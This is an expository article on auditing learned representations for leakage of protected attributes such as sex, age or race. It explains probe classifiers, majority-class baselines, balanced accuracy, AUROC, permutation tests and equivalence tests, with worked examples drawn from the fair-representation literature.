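# Testing whether a learned representation still encodes a protected attribute: linear probes, random forests and chance baselines

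## What does it mean for a representation to encode a protected attribute, and how does a probe test for it?

Software that makes predictions about people usually first uses an encoder, a function trained on data, to turn each person's record into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). Other models then make their predictions from this vector, which is called the person's representation or, in many papers, an embedding. X usually stands for the record, Z for the representation and Y for the task label, the outcome that Z should help to predict. S stands for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age or race that Z should not reveal. Most work treats S as binary, with values 0 and 1.

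Such a Z is useful in lending. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that holds the records, a bank that decides on loans and a government authority that oversees both. The bureau encodes each record X as Z and gives the bank Z instead. The bank adds its own history of who repaid, Y, and trains any model it likes.

The encoder is attractive mostly because it reduces the amount of auditing. Without it, someone has to audit every model built on the data, and *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can become unmanageable. If Z carries no trace of S, one audit of Z covers all those models, including future ones and any built by a bank with bad intentions. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018)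 distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, from an adversarial vendor, who actively tries to discriminate. A bureau that cannot see what happens to its vectors has to plan for the adversarial vendor.

All of this hangs on the "if".

### Why deleting the column fails

Removing S from the records before encoding them does not make the result neutral, because other columns correlate with S. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) observes that people often assume otherwise. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of ZIP codes, which in the United States reveal a lot about ethnicity. Lenders who practised redlining used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

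Suppose a town has two districts and two groups of equal size, and 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 live in the north. If we delete the group label S but keep the district, we can still guess S correctly 70% of the time by guessing "group 0" for northerners and "group 1" for southerners. Real records have many more columns, and a classifier can combine weak hints from a large number of them.

*LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025), for example, computed vectors from bank clients' card transactions (amounts, merchant categories and transaction types). A separate classifier, trained to predict each client's gender from the vector, reached an AUROC of 0.900 on clients outside its training data. This means that it would rank a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order 90% of the time. Simple summary statistics of the same transactions, with no trained encoder, already gave 0.877,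 so the information about gender was in the spending itself. *LATTE* uses gender prediction to benchmark how much its vectors capture, so a high score counts in their favor, but the same score would be a clear failure for a lender who had promised that the vectors hide gender.

### Invariance and leakage

What the bureau wants has an exact form. Z is invariant to S when it has the same distribution in both groups, so that for every set A of possible vectors

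P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1).

A representation Z is independent of a protected attribute S if every set of values of Z has the same probability in each group. A vector that contains the district fails this condition, because the district is "north" with probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

Equal treatment, in one particular sense, follows in a single step. Let g be the bank's decision rule, with g(Z) = 1 for approval, and let A be the set of vectors that g approves. Then

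P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) = P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1).

The middle equality holds because Z is invariant, and the outer two follow from the definition of A. The argument assumes nothing about g, so it holds for a neural network, a rule of thumb or a deliberate attempt to discriminate. Conversely, if Z is not invariant, some set A has different probabilities in the two groups, and a bank that approves exactly the applicants whose representations fall in A approves the groups at different rates.

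The guarantee covers only decisions computed from Z alone, so it no longer applies if a bank combines the vectors with its own file of addresses, which reveals the districts. Equal approval rates are also only one notion of fairness, and Madras et al. note that they are of limited use when the groups differ in how often Y = 1.

That same difference creates a trade-off between invariance and accuracy. Suppose 20% of one group and 30% of the other default on their loans. If the bank could predict default perfectly from a representation, 20% of one group and 30% of the other would have "will default" vectors, so the representation could not be invariant. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) warn in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that when Y correlates with S, an encoder trained to keep information about Y can reintroduce information about S. At the other extreme, an encoder that outputs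 the same vector for everybody is perfectly invariant but useless for predicting default.

Leakage is any dependence of Z on S that survives an attempt to remove it. One measure of leakage is the mutual information I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), which *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses for audio recordings. Here H(S) is the uncertainty about a person's group, in bits, before seeing Z, and H(S|Z) is the uncertainty after seeing it. The difference is zero exactly when Z is invariant. In the two-district town, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit and falls to about 0.88 once the district is known, so the leakage is about 0.12 bits. This seemingly small leakage is enough to predict a person's group with 70% accuracy.

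Computing this quantity directly requires the full distribution of Z in each group, which nobody has for a vector of fifty or five hundred numbers. An auditor has only a sample of people and their vectors, so the usual approach, in the audio work and elsewhere, is to train a classifier to predict S from Z and measure how well it does.

### The test, step by step

A probe is a classifier that predicts the protected attribute S from Z, the output of a frozen encoder. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) explains why a classifier can be used to compare distributions. Since S is binary, its dependence on Z is the difference between two distributions of Z, one per group, and a classifier trained to tell them apart can measure that difference. If the distributions are identical, no classifier will do better in the long run than one that ignores Z.

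1. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the test can change it.
2. Encode a sample of people whose S the auditor knows. Somebody therefore has to hold S, even if the bank never sees it.
3. Divide the people into two parts and train the probe to predict S from Z on the first part.
4. Score the probe on the second part.
5. Compare the score with chance, meaning the score available without looking at Z. For accuracy this is 50% when the groups are equal in size and takes more care when they are not.

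Step 4 is easy to get wrong. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples, so its score on them means very little. The split between training and test data must also keep all of a person's records on the same side. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) split its data this way to test a random forest that predicts sex from representations of brain scans. If scans of one person fell on both sides, the forest could recognise the person and reuse the label from training, and a high score would not be evidence that the representations encode sex in general. The forest's balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, with chance at 0.5) ran from 0.68 to 0.78 across two encoders and two collections of scans, although neither encoder had been trained to predict sex.

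### What success and failure mean

If even one crude probe predicts the protected attribute S significantly better than chance on people it wasn't trained on, then the representation Z depends on S, but a probe's failure to do so doesn't show that Z and S are independent.

A score at chance is much less conclusive. Z may be invariant, but the probe may also be too weak to express the pattern. For example, if one group's vectors lie in the middle of a line and the other's lie at both ends, no single cut-off separates them well. The sample may also be too small. The German credit dataset, a standard test bed in this field, has 1,000 people, and a faint dependence spread over thirty coordinates can easily go undetected in a sample of that size. Or the metric may be insensitive. When nine people in ten belong to one group, a probe can rank people by S rather well and still predict the larger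 group for everyone, so its accuracy is the same as if Z contained no information about S.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) defines an attribute as leaked if one can train a classifier to predict it from the representation with above-chance accuracy, and as guarded if one cannot. These definitions have the same asymmetry. One such classifier is enough to show that an attribute has leaked, but showing that it is guarded would require ruling out every classifier that anyone might train, and an experiment tries only a few.

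McNamara and his co-authors criticized the early literature for treating one learner's failure to exploit a representation as evidence that the representation was fair. They add that a bank that cares only about predicting repayment has a reason to use a weak learner, because a weak learner makes the representation look fair. Later users may not have this incentive, and Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that they may recover S if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it.

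### Where the practice came from

Fair representation learning, which tries to train encoders whose output hides S and keeps everything else, dates from *Learning Fair Representations* by Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013). Their encoder gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a small set of prototypes, and its training pushed the average probability of each prototype to be equal in the two groups. To see how much of S remained, they trained a simple predictor of S on those probabilities and compared its accuracy with that of a linear predictor on the raw data and with 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. On all three datasets, accuracy fell substantially towards 0.5. They acknowledged that the finding was specific to their method of predicting S.

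They also checked more directly, by comparing the average probability of each prototype for men and women in the Adult dataset of census records. The largest difference was 0.0027. But Louizos and his co-authors pointed out that the averages can match exactly even when the individual probabilities reveal the group. For example, members of one group might always get a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for some prototype, while members of the other get values in between.

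Their own encoder, the Variational Fair Autoencoder, produced vectors of thirty or fifty continuous numbers on the fairness datasets. It had no short list of prototypes to tabulate, so they used two probes. One was logistic regression, a linear probe whose score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data, and can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures. They plotted both accuracies beside the accuracy of random chance, and the two probes' results did not always agree.

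Researchers still use this format. In their ten-year review, Cerrato and his co-authors describe the usual evaluation as training some number of classifiers on Z and checking whether they come close to random guessing. They complain that results are hard to compare because the number of classifiers varies between papers, and papers do not always report how they were tuned. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a recent example, uses only linear probes, trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. After an attempt to remove S, the AUROC was 0.542, which the paper describes as approaching random guessing. The paper also sensibly includes probes for Y, since an encoder that had destroyed all the information in the data would also have passed the test for S.

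### Adversaries and attackers

Many encoders train jointly with a classifier of S, called an adversary, which is easy to confuse with a probe. The adversary learns to predict S from Z, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail and still preserve the information needed to predict Y. Elazar and Goldberg implement this with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged, but it flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the encoder and multiplies it by a chosen strength λ, so the encoder changes in the direction that increases the adversary's error.

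An attacker is a probe trained after the encoder is finished, to find what earlier tests missed. In Elazar and Goldberg's set-up, it uses only the vectors and their S labels, with no access to the encoder or the original text. They judge whether the attribute leaked by the attacker's score on unseen examples.

The adversary's own score is poor evidence of whether the representation still encodes the protected attribute. Edwards and Storkey say that one cannot expect to train the adversary to its optimum at each stage. In practice, the encoder and adversary take turns, one small step each, so the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. A score at chance may mean only that the adversary has not adapted to the encoder's latest changes. An attacker, by contrast, can train on a fixed representation for as long as it likes. Madras and his co-authors warn that with a weak adversary, the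 owner of the data underestimates how unfair a hostile buyer could be.

Papers differ in how they use "adversary" and "attacker", so the order of training is a better guide than the name. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "adversary" throughout *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, but theirs is an attacker because they train it separately, once they have a candidate encoder, and evaluate it on data that neither the encoder nor the classifier has used.

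## What accuracy counts as chance?

About two-thirds of the people in the Adult census data are men, so a classifier that predicts "man" for everyone is right about 67% of the time. A probe's 67% accuracy at predicting sex on this dataset is therefore not evidence of leakage. If men and women were equally common, the same accuracy would be 17 percentage points better than guessing and, in a large test sample, strong evidence of leakage. In the German credit data, where about 80% of people belong to the larger of two age groups, a probe that predicts age group with 67% accuracy does 13 points worse than predicting the larger group for everyone.

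The right comparison for plain accuracy is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always predicting the more common value of S. Let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let Ŝ be the probe's prediction. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as a weighted mean of the accuracies on the two groups:

accuracy = π · P(Ŝ = 1 | S = 1) + (1 − π) · P(Ŝ = 0 | S = 0).

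A classifier that ignores Z predicts S = 1 with the same probability q in both groups, so its accuracy is πq + (1 − π)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so accuracy is highest at q = 0 or q = 1. With π = 0.67, predicting S = 1 for everyone gives 67%, tossing a coin gives 50% and predicting S = 0 for everyone gives 33%. The 0.5 reference that Zemel and colleagues used in 2013 is therefore too low for Adult, where a probe can reach 67% without any information from Z.

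### Measures whose chance value is always 0.5

Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(Ŝ = 1 | S = 1) + P(Ŝ = 0 | S = 0)].

A classifier that ignores Z has a balanced accuracy of ½ [q + (1 − q)] = ½, whatever the group share π. Baygin and his co-authors illustrate the difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that always predicts "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has a lower accuracy, 0.949, but a higher balanced accuracy, 0.875.

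AUROC uses the probe's scores instead of its yes-or-no predictions. Let s be the score, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the representations of a random person with S = 1 and a random person with S = 0. Then

AUROC = P(s(Z₁) > s(Z₀)) + ½ P(s(Z₁) = s(Z₀)).

If Z is invariant, Z₁ and Z₀ have the same distribution, so either score is equally likely to be the higher one. With ties split evenly, the AUROC is ½. The group share doesn't affect AUROC because each comparison takes one person from each group. Baygin and colleagues checked this by copying every negative case 99 times, which cut the share of positives from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866. Average precision, another score-based measure, fell from 0.884 to 0.354 because its chance value is roughly the share of positives.

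Another option is to make the groups the same size before testing. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) does this with five racial groups, so that chance accuracy is exactly 20%, and measures leakage by how far accuracy is from 20%. AUROC is also common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a "probe-to-chance" check, in which the data owner trains a linear probe and tests whether its AUROC is close to 0.5.

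### A leak that does not raise accuracy

Plain accuracy has a worse problem than the wrong baseline, and subtracting 67% instead of 50% does not fix it.

Suppose 67% of people have S = 1, and the representation Z is a single bit. It equals 1 for 75% of the people with S = 1 and for 55% of the people with S = 0. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
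| S = 1 | 0.5025 | 0.1675 | 0.67 |
| S = 0 | 0.1815 | 0.1485 | 0.33 |

Z depends on S, but the S = 1 entry is larger in both columns. About 73% of people with Z = 1 have S = 1, as do about 53% of people with Z = 0. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts S = 1 in both cases. Its accuracy is 0.5025 + 0.1675 = 0.67, which equals the majority-class rate and can't be improved by more data or a better probe.

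The rule that predicts S = Z has an accuracy of 0.5025 + 0.1485 = 0.651, which is lower than the accuracy from ignoring Z. Its balanced accuracy is ½ (0.75 + 0.45) = 0.60. If we use Z itself as the score, the person with S = 1 has the higher score in 0.75 × 0.45 = 33.75% of pairs, and the two tie in 52.5%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is also 0.3375 + 0.2625 = 0.60.

This leak is large enough to matter in law, even though an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have passed the representation. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In the paper's version, a selection process has disparate impact if the minority group's selection rate is at most 80% of the majority's. A bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 55% of one group and 75% of the other, a ratio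 of 0.73, so it fails the rule.

Feldman and his co-authors chose the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy, because plain accuracy weights the two groups by their size and so has no direct relation to a ratio of selection rates. They prove that if some decision rule fails the 80% test, then some predictor of the protected attribute has a balanced error rate of at most ½ − β/8, where β is the minority's selection rate. In the one-bit example, β is 0.55, so the bound is 0.431, and the rule S = Z has a lower balanced error rate of 0.40.

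Balanced accuracy is a weak measure when β is small, because the bound ½ − β/8 is then very close to ½. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the approvals predict group membership with a balanced accuracy of only 0.505, although one group's approval rate is twice the other's.

### How much can stay hidden at the majority rate?

The one-bit example is a case of a general condition. Write p₁(z) and p₀(z) for the probability of the value z in the groups S = 1 and S = 0, and let S = 1 be the majority, so that π > ½. The most accurate classifier predicts whichever group is likelier given z, and its accuracy is

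Σ max{π p₁(z), (1 − π) p₀(z)},

where the sum runs over all values z (for continuous vectors, it becomes an integral). The first terms alone add up to π. The total exceeds π only if the second term is larger for some z, meaning that some value of Z makes the minority group the likelier one. Otherwise, for every z,

p₀(z) / p₁(z) ≤ π / (1 − π),

and no classifier can beat the majority-class rate.

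The right-hand side measures how much the groups can differ without changing the best accuracy. With π = 0.67 it is about 2, so a value of Z can be twice as common in the minority as in the majority with no effect on the best accuracy. It rises to 4 at π = 0.8 and 9 at π = 0.9. When the groups are the same size it is 1, so p₀(z) can never exceed p₁(z), and since both sum to 1, they must be equal everywhere. An optimal probe at chance therefore implies invariance only when the groups are the same size.

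A leak that accuracy misses can be very large. Suppose 80% of people are in the majority, a quarter of them have Z = 0, and everyone in the minority has Z = 0. People with Z = 0 are then half majority and half minority, so the best accuracy is still 80%. But everyone with Z = 1 is in the majority, and the rule S = Z has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. Balanced accuracy can't miss such a leak if the probe is optimal, because its best value is ½ plus half the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, as Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) point out in *Fair Representation*.

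In *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, Botros and Tomczak (2018) trained logistic regression to predict age group from the German credit representations of fifteen encoders. All fifteen probes scored 80.1%, exactly the majority-class rate, which almost certainly means that they predicted the larger group for everyone. Botros and Tomczak concluded from their main set of results that all the models were "as good as invariant" to such a classifier. But they also measured the difference in average predicted credit outcome between the age groups, which ranged from 0.6 to 10.1 percentage points across the fifteen encoders. The predictions come from the representation, so if it were invariant to age, the true gap would be zero. Sampling error may account for part of the 10.1-point gap in a dataset this small, but the identical probe scores give almost no information about which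 encoders hid age well.

### Absolute distance to random guess

Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, score representations by their "absolute distance to random guess", or ADRG:

ADRG = |probe accuracy − majority-class rate|.

Lower accuracy in predicting the protected attribute is better. The researchers reason that a perfectly fair representation forces a classifier to predict the majority class every time, since nothing else would be more accurate. They trained linear regression and random forests on representations from several fair classifiers and rankers, using standard datasets such as Adult and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants). They found only minimal differences between their methods and earlier ones.

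The rationale holds in only one direction. If Z is invariant, the best probe has an ADRG of zero, but the converse is false, because the one-bit representation above also has an ADRG of zero without being invariant.

The absolute value causes a second difficulty, because papers disagree about how to judge accuracy below the majority-class rate. When Cerrato and colleagues tested the Variational Fair Autoencoder, their probes' accuracy fell below that rate. They treated this as a fault and gave the encoder a fairly high ADRG, reasoning that one could invert the probe's decisions and do better than random guessing. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view, that a fair model's accuracy on the sensitive attribute should be close to the majority share or below it.

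### Does inverting the predictions work?

When the groups are unequal, inverting the predictions of a probe that scores below the majority-class rate usually does not make it beat that rate. Inverting every prediction turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a, which is above a majority-class rate of m only if a is below 1 − m. With m = 0.67, the probe would have to score under 33%. Between 33% and 67%, neither the probe nor its inverse beats always predicting the majority class.

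Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) give figures for trying this in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*. They trained a small neural network to predict sex from several encoders' representations of the Adult data, and reported the absolute difference between its accuracy and that of random guessing. The accuracy of random guessing works out at 67.4%. The last column below is 100 minus the network's accuracy.

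| Encoder | Probe accuracy (%) | Distance from 67.4 | Accuracy if inverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | 85.0 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| ML-ARL (adversarial) | 67.7 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Linear-SARL (their own) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 66.0 | 1.4 | 34.0 |
| MaxEnt-ARL (adversarial) | 65.5 | 1.9 | 34.5 |

Inverting the predictions of any probe in the table would make them much less accurate. MaxEnt-ARL has the largest distance of the four encoders, even though the probe was least accurate on its representations. Inverting that probe's predictions would not identify people's sex more accurately than predicting "male" for everyone.

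When a measure's chance value is 0.5, inverting the predictions of a classifier that scores below chance brings it above chance. For example, a balanced accuracy or AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55. Anyone who decides to invert after seeing the test score needs fresh data to confirm the result.

### What a score below the majority rate can mean

The simplest explanation is noise. A flexible probe picks up accidental patterns in its training data, so on new people it departs from the majority prediction more or less at random. When 67% of people have S = 1, each random switch from "1" to "0" lowers the probability of being right from 0.67 to 0.33. In the extreme case, a probe gives each new person the label of the most similar person in the training set. If Z is invariant, that label is no better than a random draw from the population, and the accuracy is 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%. Inverting this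 probe's predictions gives 44%.

The test set may also have a different mix of groups from the training set. A probe that always predicts the training set's majority group scores 65% if 65% of the test set belongs to that group, so the baseline has to come from the test set. Botros and Tomczak give 67.0% as the random baseline for sex on Adult, while the baseline implied by Sadeghi and colleagues is 67.4%. Seven of Botros and Tomczak's fifteen probes scored exactly 67.4%. Most likely, these seven predicted "man" for everyone and the true baseline for their test set was 67.4%. If so, their apparent 0.4-point advantage over chance comes from using the wrong baseline.

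Finally, the probe may have found a real signal but use the wrong threshold for plain accuracy. In the one-bit example, the rule S = Z has an accuracy of 65.1%, which is below the majority-class rate, but a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this rule from a probe that ignores Z and labels a random 5.6% of people as S = 0, which also scores 65.1% but has a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

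The Variational Fair Autoencoder seems to be a real case of leakage despite a low probe score. In Botros and Tomczak's experiments without an extra fairness penalty, the probe for sex on Adult scored 66.1%, below either version of the baseline. Yet income predictions from the same representation differed by 5.4 percentage points between men and women. Adult has about 45,000 records, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The representation still depended on sex, so the probe's low accuracy was not evidence that the information had been removed.

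### The same representations under AUROC

Cerrato and colleagues also computed the AUROC of their probes, and believed they were the first to do so in this kind of evaluation. Measured this way, the gains in invariance from fair representation learning were "very small". They advised later researchers to consider AUROC seriously. The 2024 ten-year review, written by some of the same people, reports both accuracy and AUROC.

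The condition derived above could plausibly explain the disagreement, although they did not test it. An encoder can reduce the best accuracy to the majority-class rate without making the groups alike, as long as no value of Z makes the minority the likelier group. The best accuracy cannot fall below that rate, but AUROC can still reflect the differences that remain.

Balanced accuracy can also miss the leak if the classifier uses the default threshold of 0.5. Unweighted logistic regression on the one-bit data would estimate P(S = 1 | Z) as about 0.73 or 0.53, depending on Z. Both estimates are above 0.5, so it would predict S = 1 for everyone, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50. To reveal the leak, the auditor has to give the two groups equal total weight in training or raise the threshold to the majority share, 0.67, which falls between the two estimates.

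Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, weight groups equally when they train an encoder to hide gender or ethnicity in face-recognition embeddings. Every training batch contains the same number of people from each group, so the adversary gains nothing by always predicting the largest group. They measure leakage as the balanced accuracy of the strongest of four kinds of attacker.

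An auditor who tunes the threshold should do so on a validation set separate from the test data, as Baygin and colleagues do in their examples. AUROC needs no threshold. The logistic regression with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at the default threshold has an AUROC of 0.60, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, and 0.73 is higher than 0.53.

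## How far from chance must a score be to mean anything?

A probe's score on a test set is only an estimate of how well it would do on the whole population. If its true accuracy is a and the n test people are an independent sample, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a) / n),

and in about 95% of samples the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of a.

A 30% test split of the German credit data has 300 people, about 69% of them men. At an accuracy of 69%, the 95% margin of error is ±5.2 percentage points. A third of the Adult census data is about 15,000 people, and at an accuracy of 67% the margin is ±0.75 points. A score three points above the majority-class rate is far outside the margin on Adult but inside it on German credit.

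The margin is a rough guide here, because the majority-class rate comes from the same test people. The probe's predictions differ from always predicting the majority only for the people it labels as the minority. If it labels 20 of the 300 people as women and 15 of those labels are correct, it gains ten correct answers, or 3.3 points. Twenty coin tosses would give 15 or more heads only 2% of the time, so this particular 3.3-point lead is fairly good evidence.

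AUROC has the same problem. If Z is invariant and the groups have n₁ and n₀ members, the standard error of the AUROC is about √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)). The tabular study mentioned earlier described an AUROC of 0.542 as approaching random guessing. That score is 1.3 standard errors above chance with 150 people per group and about 9 with 7,500 per group.

Neuroscientists have run into this problem repeatedly because they often have very few recordings. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) randomly split pure noise into two equal classes and trained standard classifiers to tell them apart. With small samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% or more. They also used the binomial distribution to calculate the accuracy a two-class result must reach to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 70% with 20 samples, 58% with 100, 54.7% with 300 and 53.6% with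 500.

### The probe as a two-sample test

A probe performs a two-sample test, an older statistical method for checking whether two samples come from the same distribution. Here the samples are the representations of the people with S = 0 and those with S = 1. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied the version whose test statistic is a classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. If the groups are the same size and their distributions are identical, this accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test examples.

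They also derived the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, the power is approximately

Φ( [ε√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)] / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The table applies the formula at the 5% level. The second column gives the difference in approval rates if a bank used the probe's predictions as its lending decisions.

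| True accuracy of the probe | Gap in approval rates | Power, 300 test people | Power, 15,000 test people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 10% | 79% |
| 52% | 4 points | 17% | over 99% |
| 55% | 10 points | 53% | over 99% |
| 60% | 20 points | 97% | over 99% |

With 300 test people, an auditor would miss a 10-point gap in approval rates almost half the time, so a finding that every method is at chance on a dataset of 1,000 people is weak evidence. Louizos and colleagues wrote that all methods "appear to be invariant" on the German credit dataset, but they reported no significance test. Agreement among several methods adds less evidence if they share the same few hundred test people, because an unlucky test set affects all of them.

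A small test set is enough to detect a large difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's neural-network test distinguished research papers from different subject categories in every trial, for all five pairs of categories, with 138 to 394 test examples. But an encoder that has even partly removed the protected attribute leaves only a faint difference, which is harder to detect.

An auditor with the same 1,000 people can gain only so much by changing the split, because moving people from the test set to the training set gives a better probe but a noisier score. A different statistic may help more. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, analysed groups with normal distributions that differ only in their means, in a setting where the number of coordinates grows with the sample size. They found that a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy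 needs about 1.8 times as many people as a direct test of the means to reach the same power. They recommend a direct test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the form of the difference is unknown.

Accuracy also discards information because it counts a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead builds its statistic from the estimated probabilities, so the test approximates the likelihood ratio test.

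### The permutation test

The binomial calculation is valid only if the test cases are independent and were not used to build the probe. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) warns in its course slides that the calculation is invalid under cross-validation, where each person's data is used for training in some rounds and testing in another. A permutation test instead repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels to measure the scores it produces by chance.

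1. Train the probe and record its score on the test people.
2. Shuffle S among all the people, so that everyone keeps their own Z but receives a randomly chosen person's S. The group sizes stay the same, but any link between Z and S disappears.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels, repeating any tuning, and score it against the shuffled labels of the test people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
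5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

In an example from Combrisson and Jerbi with 99 shuffles, a real score above all the shuffled ones has a p-value of 0.01. When people have several records each, the shuffle has to keep each person's records together, or it will break up patterns that have nothing to do with the protected attribute.

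Kim and colleagues call this the full-permutation test. Their half-permutation test trains the probe once and shuffles only the test labels, which takes much less computation. Both tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. The full test may have more power, since the half test can produce fewer distinct scores and so may set a stricter threshold than necessary.

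A random forest doesn't need a separate test set. Each tree's resample leaves some people out, so the forest can predict each person's group using only the trees trained without that person. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) combines the error of these predictions, called the out-of-bag error, with label shuffling.

When the groups are unequal, the shuffled accuracies do not centre on the majority-class rate. In the one-bit example above, where 67% of people have S = 1, the rule S = Z has an accuracy of 65.1%, which looks worse than chance. After shuffling, the same rule averages only 56.3%, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in a test set of 300. The real score is 3.5 standard deviations higher, so the permutation test would normally detect this leak. It can't detect a leak if the probe predicts S = 1 for everyone, because the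 accuracy is then exactly 67% under every shuffle. Balanced accuracy with a suitable threshold, or AUROC, is still the better statistic for the permutation test.

### Showing that a leak is small

A non-significant result is compatible with chance, but it may be equally compatible with a substantial leak. Suppose a probe scores 50% on 300 people split evenly between two groups. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 54.7%, so the probe's true accuracy could still correspond to a gap of more than nine points in approval rates between the groups.

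An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, say a balanced accuracy of 0.52, and concludes that the probe's performance is below it only if the whole one-sided interval is below it. For a fixed probe and equal groups, the standard error near chance is 0.5/√n, so the score has to satisfy

score < 0.52 − 1.645 × 0.5/√n.

If the true balanced accuracy is 0.50, the score has an 80% chance of falling below 0.50 + 0.842 × 0.5/√n. The test therefore has 80% power when these two limits meet:

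0.02 = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 3,900.

If the true value is 0.51, the distance to the margin halves and the number of test people required rises to about 15,500. The German credit dataset is too small for this test. Even if all 1,000 people in it could be used for testing and the groups were equal in size, a score of exactly 0.50 would have an upper limit of 0.526.

The required margin above chance should depend on how much harm matters. If the bank follows the probe, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 corresponds to a difference of four percentage points in approval rates, which a regulator might or might not tolerate. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) recommends fixing the smallest effect worth detecting before looking at the data. It also warns against calculating power from the observed effect, since that largely restates the test result.

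Passing an equivalence test is a statement about one probe. One that puts everyone in the same group would pass however much Z revealed.

Some neuroscientists use Bayes factors instead, and *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding* explains how to apply them to classifier accuracy. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it can support chance as well as count against it. Its value depends heavily on which alternative is compared with chance. With 150 correct predictions out of 300, the data favour chance by about 14 to 1 over a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly across accuracies from 50% to 100%, but by less than 1.3 to 1 over a true accuracy of 52%. The first figure is not strong evidence of no leakage, because it mostly rules out leaks that would have been obvious anyway.

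### Choosing the best of many

Suppose an auditor tries 20 probes on the same 300 people, split equally between two groups, and reports the highest score. If Z is invariant and the scores are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level, and the highest score will average about 55.4%. Scores from a shared test set are usually correlated, which reduces the upward bias in the highest score but doesn't remove it.

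The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a study of brain signals in patients with spinal cord injury, had 300 trials in two equal classes. Its threshold for a single test was 55.66%, slightly higher than Combrisson and Jerbi's because the test was two-sided. Correcting for 14 tests raised the threshold to 58.43%.

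This correction is stricter than necessary when the probes make similar mistakes. A permutation test can account for this overlap. The auditor runs all the probes on each shuffle of the labels, keeps only the highest score each time, and compares the highest score on the real labels with these. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* corrects its p-values this way, using the maximum accuracy across all tests in each of 1,000 shuffles.

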